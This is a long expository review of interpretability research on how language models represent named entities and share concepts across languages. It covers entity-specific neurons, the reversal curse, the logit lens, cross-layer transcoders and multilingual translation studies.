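The model first has the whole name available at the name's last token. According to *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025), Meng and colleagues showed in 2022, by patching activations, that early layers encode information about the entity at this token. In 2023, Geva and colleagues developed this into an account of how models recall facts. In "The Golden Gate Bridge opened in", attention in the early layers would bring "Golden" and "Gate" to the position of "Bridge". MLP layers there would then add what the model has stored about the bridge, such as its city, colour and opening year. Attention heads at "in" would fetch the year, because that is the property needed to complete the sentence.

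Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, built a tool that takes a model's vector at any position and layer and uses the same model to turn it into a name. They applied it to "The City of Lights iconic landmark" in Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft. At "Lights", the tool produced "City of Lights" at layer 6 and "Paris" at layer 26. At "landmark", it produced "Eiffel Tower" at the last layer, although that name isn't in the text. This is a single example, and the tool produces a name whether or not there is an entity to find. For example, it produced "U.S. News & World Report" for "The" before any layer had processed the word.

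### Neurons that respond to one entity

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) tried to find the point at which a model recognises an entity. The title refers to an old hypothesis in neuroscience that the brain has individual cells for particular people, such as one's grandmother. The researchers looked for similar "entity cells" among the neurons (individual pattern detectors) in the model's MLP layers.

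They gave a model prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the name. Some neurons are always more active than others, so they subtracted each neuron's average over 399 generic prompts and divided by its standard deviation. If $z_i$ is the result for prompt $i$, the neuron's stability score is

$$S = \frac{\big(\text{mean of } z_i\big)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z_i + \epsilon},$$

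where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A high score means that the neuron responds strongly whatever the prompt asks about the entity. For example, a neuron with values of 10 and 12 scores 121, while one with values of 4 and 18 has the same mean but scores only 17. The neuron with the highest score in the whole network is the candidate entity cell.

Yona and colleagues did this for 200 popular entities in seven models. The results were clearest in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. The search covered all of its 28 layers, and for 99 percent of the entities the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5. This fits the account in which early layers assemble the entity and later steps use it.

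To test whether recall depends on these neurons, the team multiplied a neuron's activation by a factor that they lowered from 1 to −3. They measured recall by comparing the probability of the correct answers with their probability when an unfamiliar name replaced the entity's. When the factor for Barack Obama's neuron was −3, recall of facts about him fell from 1 to 0.12, while recall of facts about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 candidate neurons, 131 had a similarly selective effect.

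They also tested whether activating a cell is enough to make the model recall the entity. They replaced the name in a question with X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", set the vector at X to the average over many entities, and then activated the entity's cell. An answer counted as correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely. On 109 questions that the model could answer when given the real name, this restored the answer 63.3 percent of the time, compared with 1.8 percent for the average vector alone and 1.8 percent when another entity's cell was activated. By a slightly different criterion, one neuron was enough for 74 of the 131 entities, and using several raised this only to 75.

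Finally, Yona and colleagues varied how the names were written. Most alternative spellings and phrasings of "Barack Obama" led to the same top neuron. "FBI" and its expanded form, which have no words in common, also shared a top neuron, as did versions of "Paris" in several scripts. A rule that detects one string of characters could not recognize all the forms of a name.

Most of these neurons were already present after pretraining on next-token prediction, so later instruction tuning can't have created them. When the team repeated the search on the instruction-tuned version of the same model, it found the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities.

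### How far the entity cells go

Yona and colleagues acknowledge that they searched for entity cells using only two prompts per entity, which can make individual results unstable. A neuron with weak activations of 2.00 and 2.01 would score about 800, far more than one with 10 and 12, because its two values happen to be close. The suppression test partly guards against such false matches, since an irrelevant neuron is unlikely to affect recall of just one entity. For the activation test, the team tried up to nine strengths per entity and reported the best one, which they say may make the results look better than a fixed strength would.

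The evidence on different names for an entity is also limited, consisting mainly of three examples, all famous entities. The team checked which neuron scored highest for each variant of a name. A stronger test would be to suppress the Obama neuron and see whether the model also fails to recall facts about him when a question misspells or translates his name. The team also didn't test descriptions such as "the 44th president".

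Their list of all 200 cells includes some that seem to respond to a word rather than an entity. Troy and Helen of Troy have the same top neuron, although one is a city and the other a person. Madrid shares its neuron with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Japan with the Empire of Japan. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the team measured the activations at that word. But Mexico and New Mexico have different neurons in different layers, so the word "New" must have made a difference.

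More seriously, the results don't carry over well to other models. The table shows how many of the 200 candidates selectively affected recall, and how many of those entities the model could recall when the team activated up to five of their neurons.

| Model | Selective effect on recall | Recall restored by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
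| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In the last four models, the top neuron stayed exactly the same in only 30 to 50 percent of attempts when the form of a name changed. In OLMo, suppressing a neuron also damaged recall of the control entity.

All of these models learned by next-token prediction, so the objective alone doesn't determine whether a model develops a separate neuron for an entity. The other models may still have a unified state for Obama, because a search for single neurons would miss a feature spread across many neurons. Templeton and colleagues found that most of the features they extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet had no closely matching neuron.

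### What the last token keeps of a name

Morand and colleagues question whether the last token of a name represents the whole entity. They took that token's vector from a middle layer, put it into the model in place of an input token, and trained one extra vector to prompt the model to write out the name. Models reproduced at most 65 percent of the names exactly. When the researchers also supplied the original text, Phi-2 reached 93 percent, because it could copy the name from the text. They conclude that the last token does not, in general, encode the full name, contrary to what much earlier work assumed.

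But the models treated names differently from other text. When Morand and colleagues trained the method on arbitrary sequences of three tokens, it recovered only 9 percent of them, and only 19 percent even with the original text available. A name's frequency in the training data mattered more than its length in tokens. The model can recover a frequent name from its last token almost as if the name were a single item in the vocabulary. For a rare name, it seems to leave the pieces at their original positions and collect them through attention when they are needed.

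Reproducing a name is also different from identifying an entity. If a model had identical vectors for "NYC" and "New York City", the vector could not show which name the text used, and at least one of the names would fail the test. That model would therefore score lower than one whose vectors preserve the spelling, even though its representation of the entity is more unified. Morand and colleagues recognise this problem and treat their score as a lower bound. They also found that wrong answers were usually close in meaning to the right ones.

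Another of their experiments suggests that the last token's vector represents the entity more than its spelling. The model reproduced names more accurately from the average of all the token vectors in a name than from the last one alone, but the average was worse for identifying which country a landmark is in. A linear map trained on 50 landmarks found the right country 74 percent of the time from the last token's vector alone.

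This qualifies the entity-cell results but doesn't contradict them. That study used 200 entities, all popular, and for popular entities we would expect the last token to hold most of what the model needs. As in the argument from prediction, the pressure to represent an entity separately should be weakest for entities that rarely appear in the corpus.

### One name for two things and two names for one

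Sakata and colleagues studied a much larger set of names, including obscure ones. A model has to distinguish entities that share a name, such as Georgia the country and Georgia the US state, and recognize when different names refer to the same entity, such as the team called both "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby".

The researchers ran about 160,000 sentences through five models, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and took the vector at the last token of each name. They gave the model every sentence twice and used the name's second occurrence, so that the vector could also reflect the words after the name, which can help identify the entity. For each entity, they then averaged the vectors of its mentions and compared the vectors nearest to that average with the entity's own vectors. The score is 1 if the two groups are the same, and falls if the nearest vectors include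 those of other entities or leave out some of the entity's own.

Scores were about 0.8 to 0.9 for ambiguous names, which refer to several entities, and 0.66 to 0.8 for entities with several names. The two ranges aren't directly comparable, because one test groups the data by name and the other by entity. Both were well above the scores for fixed word vectors. In Llama 2 7B, the score for ambiguous names rose from 0.38 before the first layer to 0.87 at layer 8, and the score for entities with several names rose from 0.30 to 0.81. The second score declined in later layers, perhaps because those layers are used to predict the next word.

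The models had more trouble when the names looked very different. Sakata and colleagues measured this difference as the number of letters one would have to change to turn one name into another, divided by the length of the longer name. Scores dropped noticeably when the average difference exceeded 0.8. For example, Llama 2 7B scored 0.5 for Saski Baskonia, a basketball team also known as Taugrés.

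The model's answers became less consistent too. The researchers took 20 organisations that each had several similar names and 20 that each had very different names, and had Llama 2 7B complete sentences such as "X was founded in" with each name. Its most common answer for an organisation accounted for 71 percent of the completions in the first group and 39 percent in the second. The local-rules view predicts that answers will change with the wording, as they did here. However, an organisation with very different names may also have one that rarely appears in the training data, and the model may not recognise it.

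Two features of the method could make the clusters look tidier than they are. The researchers reduced each vector to 20 dimensions with a technique that uses the entity labels to find the directions that best separate the entities. Like a probe, this shows that the original vectors contain the information, but not that they form such neat groups. Sentences about a basketball team also tend to mention games and players whichever name they use, so two mentions could have similar vectors because their topics match. Comparing the model with fixed word vectors doesn't rule this out, because those vectors don't reflect the rest of the sentence. A better baseline would average the word vectors of the whole sentence.

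Sakata and colleagues also tested whether a model can use these vectors. For example, they inserted a vector from a mention of San Francisco into a question about whether X refers to San Diego or San Francisco. Llama 2 13B chose correctly about 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Accuracy was only slightly higher for entities with better-separated vectors (a correlation of 0.18), so the measured separation explains little of what the model can do with an entity.

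### From a definition to a word

Descriptions are a harder test than aliases, because a description may not share any words with the name. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave base models dictionary-style descriptions and had them supply the word. For example, "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky" and "Earth's natural satellite" both describe "moon". LLaMA3-70B gave the exact word for 79.5 percent of the descriptions with one example of the task in the prompt, and for 89.5 percent with 24 examples.

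Xu and colleagues checked whether the model was just copying from the prompt. They included the test description in the prompt but paired it with a wrong answer, such as a capital letter. When this was the only example, the model repeated the letter. As they added correct examples for other concepts, it increasingly gave the right word instead. It also did worse when they scrambled the descriptions' word order, so it wasn't responding to keywords alone.

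The vectors that the model computed from descriptions kept nearly the same pattern of similarities whichever examples were in the prompt. The pattern with 24 examples correlated at 0.97 with the pattern with 120. These vectors also matched human judgements better than fixed word vectors did. On a standard set of word pairs that people had rated for similarity, the correlation with those ratings was 0.78 for LLaMA3-70B and 0.46 for the word vectors. This counts against the view that simple co-occurrence statistics are enough, although a description in a prompt also gives the model information that a fixed vector lacks.

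This setup makes it easier to unify descriptions than ordinary text does, because the model has to produce the described word immediately after the description. Two descriptions of the moon therefore have the same correct next token, which gives any good predictor a reason to represent them similarly at that point. Zhao and Thrampoulidis's theory gives identical vectors to contexts with identical continuations for the same reason. In an article, a verb might follow "Earth's natural satellite", and the model might not compute the same state. Xu and colleagues warn that models don't necessarily use these representations when they generate ordinary text. The concepts in their study are also mostly kinds of objects, such as moons and cheetahs, which training text describes often, so the findings may not extend to an individual who appears in only a few documents.

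### Facts that models learn in only one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented people, whom no model could have read about before. One such fact was "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept the same order, with the name first for some facts and the description first for others.

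When the training text put the description before the name, the largest GPT-3 model could supply the name from the description 96.7 percent of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1 percent of the time. When the text put the name first, accuracy was 50 percent in the trained direction and zero in reverse, where the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and training on other facts in both orders did not help.

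The same problem seems to affect models' answers about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33 percent of the time, even though Berglund and colleagues counted one correct answer in ten attempts as a success. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Base Llama models showed a similar gap, so later training isn't the cause.

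The training signal explains the asymmetry. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a sentence of the form "A is B" directly reinforces predicting B from A but not A from B. The model learns to predict "Daphne Barrington" in the sentence about her, but only from the text before her name, and the film's title comes after it.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that this problem persists even with trillions of tokens, because word frequencies are so uneven. A few facts appear constantly and in every order, but most are rare and may appear in only one order.

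The model could still have a unified state for Daphne Barrington and another for the film, with a stored link that runs only from her to the film. In the account of fact recall above, the MLP layers would add the film to the stream at her name, but nothing would add her to the stream at the film's title. However, "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" also refers to her, so if this description doesn't lead to her name, the model has not fully unified the different ways of referring to her.

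The result also shows how a trained predictor can differ from an ideal one. People often vary the order in which they state a fact, so after reading "A is B", a good predictor should assign a higher probability to "B is A". Berglund and colleagues found that models don't learn to do this from training documents, although they can easily reverse a fact in the prompt. Gradient descent directly strengthens only the predictions that occur in the training text, and other predictions change only as a side effect of those updates.

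### Where the reversal curse stands in 2026

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that models trained with ordinary next-token prediction still fail to reverse facts they have seen in only one direction. The experiments used four sets of invented facts, including the fictional celebrities. Models saw many other facts from these sets in both directions, which should have taught them that the relations are reversible, but their accuracy on the reversed test facts was near zero on all four sets.

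They then tried two kinds of training that hide parts of a sentence. In masked language modelling, the model fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. The other method kept next-token prediction but put a copy of each sentence, with some words blanked out, before the full sentence. If the copy hides "Daphne Barrington" but shows the film's title, the model sees the title before it has to predict her name. On the celebrity facts, accuracy on reversed questions rose to 86 percent with masked language modelling and 45 percent with the blanked-out copies. When the researchers never hid the names that the reversed questions ask for, accuracy fell back to zero on every dataset where they could run this test.

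The success with blanked-out copies means that next-token prediction can produce reversible knowledge if the training data require it. Filling in blanks may also help during pretraining. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which learned partly by filling in missing spans of text, scored about 80 percent on one reversal task, while Llama scored zero.

But Coda-Forno and colleagues found little sign that the successful models had merged the two directions into a single fact. Just before the answer, the model's state for a fact was far from its state for the reversed fact. With the blanked-out copies, a linear classifier given the difference between two states could not tell whether they came from a fact and its reverse or from two unrelated facts. The researchers conclude that both methods probably lead the model to store each fact twice. Some distance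 between the states is unavoidable, since the model is about to produce the film in one case and the director in the other. The experiment is therefore better evidence against a single record for each fact than against a single state for each person.

In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) reduced the reversal curse by adding sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data, even though these sentences don't include whom Alice is married to. After fine-tuning with them, a 1-billion-parameter model answered 50 percent of reversed questions, compared with almost none without them.

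They attribute this to gradient descent's tendency to find simple solutions. They prove that training a one-layer transformer tends towards weights with a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. A simplified example with one couple shows why this matters. The rows of the matrix stand for Alice and Bob as the subject of the question, and the columns stand for Alice and Bob as the answer. The sentence "Alice's husband is Bob" requires a 1 in the top right corner, and a model that can reverse the fact also needs a 1 in the bottom left.

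| Training data | Without the reverse link | With the reverse link |
|---|---|---|
| The marriage only | $\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$, norm 1 | $\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$, norm 2 |
| The marriage and the two names | $\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$, norm 2.24 | $\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$, norm 2 |

Adding the reverse link makes the weights more complex if the model learns only about the marriage, but simpler if it also has to map each name to itself. So a preference for simplicity can favor or discourage connecting two names, depending on the other sentences in the data. The proof assumes that the model already represents "wife" as the opposite of "husband", which may be reasonable after pretraining but wouldn't be true at the start.

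### Why training has to state a fact in several ways

Even in the trained direction, a model may memorise a sentence without attaching the fact to the person. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models from scratch on six-sentence biographies of 100,000 invented people. One of these people, Anya Briar Forger, was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta in Menlo Park. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half.

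When trained on one biography per person, with the sentences in a fixed order, the models learned the texts but could answer hardly any questions about the other half. Larger models and longer training didn't help. Accuracy rose substantially when the training data included several differently worded biographies of each person, or when the sentences were in random order.

When the training data included varied versions of each biography, a nearly linear probe could read a person's properties from the activations at the name. With only one version, the information was spread over the other words of the biography. The model could then produce a person's field of study, such as "communications", after reading the preceding sentences, but not from the name alone.

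When the sentences about a person always come in the same order, the loss gives a model little reason to attach facts to her name. The dataset has 67,200 possible birth dates and at least 100 possible birth towns, so a date and a town together almost always identify one person. The model can therefore predict the details of her studies from the previous two or three sentences as well as it could from her name. When the order is random, the sentence about her studies sometimes comes first, and the model then has only her name to predict from.

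Including questions in the original training has a similar effect. When Allen-Zhu and Li included questions about half of the people, the model correctly answered 86.6 percent of questions about the other half, even with just one biography per person. The text still had to train the model to connect names with individual properties, but not for every person.

Earlier work on masked prediction had found a milder version of the problem. Heinzerling and Inui (2020), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases*, trained models on statements such as "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" and then changed the wording of the query. The models could answer if the new wording was very similar, but needed 5 to 100 further examples if it was less similar.

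Allen-Zhu and Li report that Jiang and colleagues confirmed the biography results on a pretrained Llama model with 7 billion parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li also got similar results in a later experiment with 20 million people. These results may also help explain why Yona and colleagues found their clearest entity cells for famous people and places. Many documents describe Obama in different words and give the facts in different orders, and his name is often the only clue they share. This variation would push a model to organise facts around his name, whereas a single document about a person would not.

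However, less famous people may benefit from what a model learns about famous ones. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave only some of the invented people varied biographies, accuracy also improved significantly for those who had just one. Text about some people can therefore push a model to attach facts to other people's names.

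## Different languages: what multilingual models share and keep apart

A model could store a word and its translation separately and still predict text just as well. Researchers test whether trained models do this by running the same sentence through a model in several languages and comparing the activations.

### The opposite of "small"

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model, complete a sentence about the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active in all three languages. These features led to a concept of largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the prompt.

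To trace these steps, the researchers used a second network with sparse features, like those of a sparse autoencoder, to imitate the model's MLP layers. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the predicted word, and kept only the most influential ones. In the French version, early features at "petit" respond to the size it describes. At the last position, features in the first few layers indicate that the text is in French, and features in the middle layers respond to the request for an opposite. The size and opposite features activate multilingual features that favour words for "large", and the French-language features steer the output to a French word.

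The three computations partly overlap. Of the 27 features the researchers grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three traces.

The researchers then swapped each part of the computation separately.

| Part | What they replaced | What they put in its place | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Features for opposites | Features for synonyms, from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
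| Operand | Features for the size of "small" | Features for heat, from an English prompt with "hot" | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | Features for the prompt's language | Features for another language | The opposite of "small" in the other language |

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, synonym features from an English sentence had the right effect in a Chinese one. If models relied on separate rules for each wording, those features should have done nothing useful in Chinese. The result is also hard to explain with word counts alone. The theory of word counts predicts a circle of months in English and another in Chinese. But unless some words or documents link the two languages, the counts don't determine how one circle is rotated relative to the other, so a direction taken from English could mean anything in Chinese. The English features worked in Chinese without any rotation,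 so the two languages must use some of the same directions.

The swaps did require unnaturally strong activations. To turn opposites into synonyms, the researchers set the synonym features to six times their normal activation. The new answer took over at about four times, with similar thresholds in all three languages. Their method also can't trace changes in which tokens the attention heads attend to, and the opposite features seem to act on "large" mainly through such changes. Anthropic says that even on short prompts the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

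### Counting shared features in ordinary text

"Small" is one of the commonest words in any language, so the team also measured sharing on paragraphs about many topics. They had Claude translate each paragraph into French and Chinese and listed the features that became active anywhere in each version. If $A$ and $B$ are the lists for two versions of a paragraph, the overlap is

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

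the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one. For example, two lists of 400 features with 200 in common have an overlap of 200/600, or one third. Unrelated paragraphs in the same pair of languages provided a baseline.

Most features near the input and output were specific to one language, but translations shared more features in the middle layers. Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The increase was especially large for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese, pairs that use different scripts.

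The larger model shares more across languages, which suggests that forming a feature general enough to serve several languages takes capacity. If models shared features only to save space, we might expect the smaller model to share more, because it has less room for separate ones. But these are only two models, and they may differ in more than size.

We also can't tell from this measurement whether a model recognises the same individual in two languages. A paragraph about the Golden Gate Bridge and its French translation would share features for bridges, traffic and engineering even if the model had separate features for the bridge's English and French names. Using paragraphs about other bridges as the baseline, instead of unrelated paragraphs, would remove this effect.

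### Reading Chinese text through English words

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that this kind of sharing is general. The name comes from a theory in neuroscience that a region of the brain combines information from sight, hearing and other senses. In a language model, the hub would be a space in the middle layers where inputs with similar meanings lie close together, whatever their language.

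Their first test used 5,260 English sentences with professional Chinese translations. For each pair, they measured how similar the activations were at the last token, then subtracted the average similarity of sentences that weren't translations of each other. Translations were more similar than this baseline, most clearly in the middle layers. This held for Llama 2 and Llama 3, which were trained mostly on English; Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese; and BLOOM, whose training data were more balanced.

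They then tried to read the middle layers with the logit lens, a method that the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The lens applies the model's final step, multiplication by the unembedding matrix $O$ and then the softmax, to an activation $h_\ell$ from an earlier layer:

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}(O\,h_\ell).$$

The result is roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. For example, if the text so far is the Chinese for "This paper is so hard to", the next word might be 写 ("write"), and the lens shows whether the activation is closer to the Chinese word or the English one.

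Wu and colleagues ran Llama 3 on 1,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia. In the early layers, the lens found neither the Chinese token nor the English one better than chance. From layer 17 to layer 31, near the output, it gave the English token a higher probability than the Chinese one, even though both the text and the model's final prediction were Chinese. In Baichuan-2, English text passed through a stage closer to Chinese. BLOOM had no clear intermediate language. Its middle activations were mostly closest to symbols with no obvious meaning, though it too gave translations similar representations.

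To test whether models use the shared space, Wu and colleagues took the difference between Llama 3's middle-layer activations for "Good" and "Bad" and added it to, or subtracted it from, the model's activations on Spanish or Chinese text. The continuations became more positive or more negative accordingly. On Spanish text, the English words worked about as well as "Bueno" and "Malo", usually with little loss of fluency. They chose middle-layer activations because vectors in the unembedding matrix may line up across languages for other reasons. The test supports a shared representation of sentiment, but sentiment is a very broad property, and a model could share it between languages while still representing a specific entity, such as a bridge, separately in each one.

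The same approach works on numerals. With the input "4=1+", the researchers shifted the model's activation away from the English word "three" and towards "two". At the best strength, the model completed more than 90 percent of such sums with the smaller number followed by "+1", as in "4=1+2+1". The changed number is good evidence that English words and digits share a representation. The added "+1" is weaker evidence, because by then the "2" is part of the text and available to the model as input.

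### Is the shared space English?

Some researchers have argued, based on findings from the logit lens, that models translate their input into English, reason in English and translate back. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trace this idea to two papers. Wendler and colleagues (2024) found that intermediate layers predict English tokens before tokens of the target language, and Schut and colleagues (2025) reported that representations are biased towards English whatever the input.

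But the lens can make a neutral activation look English. Let $m$ be a direction for the idea of writing, and let $e$ and $z$ be directions for English and Chinese, all of length one and perpendicular to each other. Suppose the unembedding vector is $m + 0.2e$ for "write" and $0.6m + 0.8z$ for 写. An activation of $5m$ has no English or Chinese component, yet "write" scores 5 and 写 scores 3, which makes the English word about seven times as likely. If a later layer adds $4z$, the score for 写 rises to 6.2 and the model writes Chinese. The lens would have shown an English stage only because the vector for "write" is closer to $m$ than the vector for 写 is.

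In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the multilingual features for "large" have stronger direct effects on the English word than on its translations, which depend more on features for producing the word in a particular language. Anthropic's researchers conclude that the features are genuinely multilingual but that English is the default output.

Training a model without English is the best way to test whether sharing depends on it. Harrasse and colleagues trained four 12-layer models of about 178 million parameters on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. The share of English ranged from 90 to 20 percent, and the other languages split the rest equally. They trained a fifth model on equal parts of the four languages other than English. All the models used a tokenizer built from equal amounts of the five languages, so that the tokens would not favour whichever language dominated training.

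They analysed these models with cross-layer transcoders, the kind of network that Anthropic used on Claude 3.5 Haiku. A cross-layer transcoder computes features from the input $h_\ell$ to each MLP layer and uses them to reconstruct the output of that layer and all later ones:

$$z_\ell = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell} h_\ell + b_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat m_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell \to \ell'} z_\ell + b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'}.$$

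Here $z_\ell$ lists the strengths of the features at layer $\ell$, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and $\hat m_{\ell'}$ approximates the MLP output at layer $\ell'$. Because one feature can contribute to many layers, a concept that persists through the network needn't appear as a new feature at each layer.

For every feature $f$, the researchers counted the text sequences in each language that activated it. If $p_l(f)$ is the share of those sequences in language $l$, the feature's multilingual score is the entropy

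$$H(f) = -\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l(f) \log p_l(f),$$

rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A feature that responds only to Arabic scores 0, one that responds equally often to two languages scores 0.43, and one that responds equally to all five scores 1.

In all the 12-layer models, average scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the output. The model that never saw English showed the same pattern, peaking in layers 5 and 6. Multilingual middle layers therefore don't require English, or any dominant language. In 4-layer models trained on translated children's stories, all layers scored about the same, so the pattern may appear only in models with enough layers.

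A feature can score high without representing the same meaning in each language, since a feature for the start of a sentence would also respond to all five. The researchers' traces of individual predictions are more informative. On prompts about the seasons, for example, features in the middle layers formed multilingual groups, while the early and late ones were mostly language-specific. The traces for determiners, such as "the", remained largely language-specific throughout, as one might expect, because their use depends on each language's grammar.

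The mixture still had an effect. As English grew from 20 to 90 percent of the data, the overlap between other languages' features and English ones rose from 77 to 84 percent. The other languages overlapped more with each other, at 89 percent, so the sharing doesn't depend on English. The experiment doesn't establish Harrasse and colleagues' claim that the shared space is an architectural property, because it varied the languages but kept the same type of architecture and the same objective.

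They also found which part of these models determines the output language. A few features in the last layers were active on 50 to 100 percent of the tokens in their language. When the researchers switched off the features for one language and added those for another, words in the new language rose sharply in the model's ranking of possible next words, though getting the right word usually took further adjustments. Dominant languages had fewer of these features, which fits the idea that a model needs less machinery to produce its default language.

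This division can explain why a model performs worse in some languages even if it shares concepts between them. Arabic words often broke into small fragments, and the first layers had to reassemble them before the model could connect them to shared concepts. When the researchers trained a model further on Arabic, Chinese or German, the features that changed most were in the last layers, and the model mainly improved at producing text in that language.

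### Do models translate through the shared space?

Translation is a natural test of a shared space. A model that translated between eight languages by separate routes would need 56 of them, one for each direction between each pair, whereas a model with a common representation would only need to convert each language to and from it. Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, looked for evidence of a common representation in Llama-3.1-8B and models from the multilingual Aya family.

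They first tried to predict how well a model translates from language $S$ to language $T$ using its scores $l_S$ and $l_T$ on tests within each language:

$$t_{ST} = \beta_0 + \beta_S l_S + \beta_T l_T.$$

With scores from a multiple-choice knowledge test, this formula explained 73.9 percent of the variance in Llama's translation quality. Adding a term for the product $l_S l_T$ raised that to 74.1 percent. The product is a crude proxy for a route between two particular languages, because it can't single out a pair such as Spanish and Portuguese. But when the researchers gave every language one score as a source and another as a target, those scores explained 93 percent of the variance for Llama and 88 percent for Aya-23-8B, which leaves little for anything specific to a pair to explain.

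The target language mattered more than the source. For Llama, average quality varied about nine times as much between target languages as between source languages. This agrees with Harrasse and colleagues' finding about the last layers. However, the quality measure counts matching word sequences, so fluent wording may raise the score more than preserved meaning does.

Next, Brinton and colleagues estimated how much each attention head contributes to a correct translation. They measured how much the model's probability for a correct translation dropped when they replaced the source sentence with a different one, and estimated how much of this drop depends on the head's output at the end of the source sentence. The most widely used heads ranked among the top 20 for all 56 translation directions between eight languages. Most top heads either consistently helped or consistently hurt correct translation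 across directions.

When Brinton and colleagues replaced the outputs of the ten most helpful heads with their average values, translation worsened about twice as much as when they did the same to random heads in the same layers. The model also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones in the multiple-choice test, which involves no translation. The effect on judging grammar was smaller, and they accept that the heads are not completely independent of the task.

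These results show that the model reuses components for different languages, which doesn't necessarily mean it shares representations. A single head could carry a French-specific vector in one sentence and a Turkish-specific vector in the next. We need evidence like Anthropic's swaps to tell whether the vectors themselves mean the same thing across languages.

The last experiment comes closer to testing this. The researchers trained Llama further on text that was 80 percent Xhosa, a language of southern Africa, and 20 percent English, French and German, with no translations. On a standard scale from 0 to 100, its score for translating Xhosa into English rose from 16.8 to 24.8. Training on matched Xhosa and English sentences instead raised it to 24.9. For TinyAya-3B, training without translations produced 73 percent of the improvement that matched sentences did. Getting better at predicting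 Xhosa therefore also made the models better at translating it into English. Both models could already translate some Xhosa, so the training strengthened an existing connection. Brinton and colleagues leave open whether forming that connection in the first place requires translated text.

### How a second language changes English

If languages share features, learning Chinese might change how a model represents English. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested this in *Double Trouble* with 40 matched models of 310 million parameters. Some learned only English, and others learned English and one other language (Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German). The researchers compared where the models placed English concepts. For example, on a scale from red to white, a bilingual model might place "wedding dress" closer to red than an English-only model does.

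Two separately trained networks use different coordinates, so the researchers first rotated one model's vectors to match the other's as closely as possible on 3,000 common English words. They then took 1,000 other concepts and 50 contrasts such as red and white. For each contrast, they measured the average difference

$$D = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{w}\big|\langle x_w^a, u^a\rangle - \langle x_w^b, u^b\rangle\big|,$$

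where $x_w^a$ and $x_w^b$ are the two models' vectors for concept $w$, and $u^a$ and $u^b$ are the directions from one end of the contrast to the other. English-only models also differ from one another if they start from different random weights. The researchers therefore subtracted the average difference between such models and called the remainder the excess.

They compared each bilingual model with an English-only model in four ways. The table shows the median excess across the eight languages and the average difference between English-only models.

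| What both models had the same amount of | English documents | Median excess | Average between English-only models |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | Shared | 0.16 | 2.26 |
| English text | Separate | 0.18 | 2.26 |
| Total training | Shared | 0.53 | 3.20 |
| Total training | Separate | 0.32 | 3.20 |

The excess was positive in all 32 comparisons, so a second language moved English concepts more than an average change of random seed did. But the median excess was only 7 to 17 percent of the disagreement that a new seed produces, so most of the disagreement between the models is unrelated to the second language.

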